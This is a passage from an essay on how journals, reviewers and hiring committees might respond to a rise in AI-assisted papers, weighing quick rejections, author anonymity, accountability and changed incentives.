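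Munger's solution lets an editor reject a paper for bad writing without having to prove that AI wrote it or that the author was careless. It also saves time, because he estimates that a full review takes about 20 times as long as an immediate rejection. On that figure, a journal that immediately rejects 75 of every 100 manuscripts, instead of 50, does 600 units of work instead of 1,100. Munger also thinks it plausible that journals should run everything through an AI-text detector in the short run. But his special issue allows AI at every stage, provided that the authors verify the output and it is good.

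In *why reject the best?*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2026), who co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, asks what anyone loses by publishing an AI paper that meets rigorous standards and whose authors disclose where it came from. For a proof that software has checked line by line, the answer is very little. Rejecting it because of its origin would deprive readers of a true result.

This view is right that a journal's purpose is to publish good work, but editors often can't tell whether work is good by reading it. They can see that an argument is muddled but not that a measurement never happened. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, written by a journal's editor, reports that immediate rejections rose to 75%, which kept the extra workload small because the slop was easy to recognise. The editor worries about what will happen when competent researchers use AI to produce papers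 that get past the editor and the reviewers.

Reviewers who signed the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* have drawn the opposite conclusion from Munger's. They decline to review papers whose prose seems mostly AI-generated. They accept that such prose is an imperfect sign, but argue that reviewers normally assume the authors chose each claim deliberately and can defend it, and that AI-written text gives them less reason to assume so. This is a fair way for volunteers to decide how to spend their time, but as a test of carelessness it would wrongly exclude someone who checked everything and let a model write it up, perhaps because English is their third language.

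Rejection on merit also leaves careless authors free to try elsewhere, so it lowers *G* only to the extent that bad papers fail everywhere.

Judging work by its author's name has a serious drawback. In an experiment by Huber and colleagues, referees judged the same paper far more favorably under a Nobel laureate's name than under a junior co-author's. The more than 3,300 researchers invited to review the paper were also more willing to do so when they saw the laureate's name.

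A flood of papers could increase this bias. *The productivity shock coming to academic publishing* (2026) predicts that overwhelmed journals may use name recognition and institutional prestige to decide what to read. They would then be less likely to read an honest newcomer's work because of other people's slop. TMLR is taking this risk by planning to relax author anonymity so that authors can submit public tools and websites with their papers.

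A venue can hide names during review and reveal them afterwards. ICLR keeps authors anonymous while reviewers decide, but expects them to be willing to publicly put their names to their paper whatever the outcome. This prevents fame from influencing the verdict and still leaves the author answerable. Because the policy also covers rejected papers, someone who submits ten careless papers to ICLR and gets one accepted can't be sure that the other nine will stay secret. The drawback is that a student whose honest first attempt fails has to live with a public rejection.

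### Do the two approaches compete?

If a committee judges an author only on a few chosen works, it never looks at the careless papers. It could instead give credit only for the chosen works but check the whole record for serious findings against the author. Reading three papers takes days, while searching for an author's retractions takes minutes if an identifier links the papers to the right person. The committee would have to distinguish carelessness from honest error, or the check would punish people who corrected themselves.

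In other respects the two approaches depend on each other. A yearly cap and an exam both rely on the same reliable identities as lasting accountability, because otherwise one person could submit under three names or have someone else sit the exam. Accountability, in turn, depends on committees doing more than counting papers. If they only count, a bad paper still adds to its author's total, and being permanently linked to it does the author no harm. Committees that read papers and ask about them are more likely to discover carelessness, which raises *p*, and to care about it, which raises *L*.

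Changing what is rewarded should do more than blame to deter work that is correct but pointless, because such work contains nothing false to expose. Blame is better suited to invented references and fabricated data, which are easier to prove and which an author could, with luck, include among three chosen papers without being caught. Blame is also quicker to introduce, because a journal or preprint server can start holding authors responsible on its own, whereas escaping the trap Pal and Park describe requires enough departments to change how they hire at about the same time.
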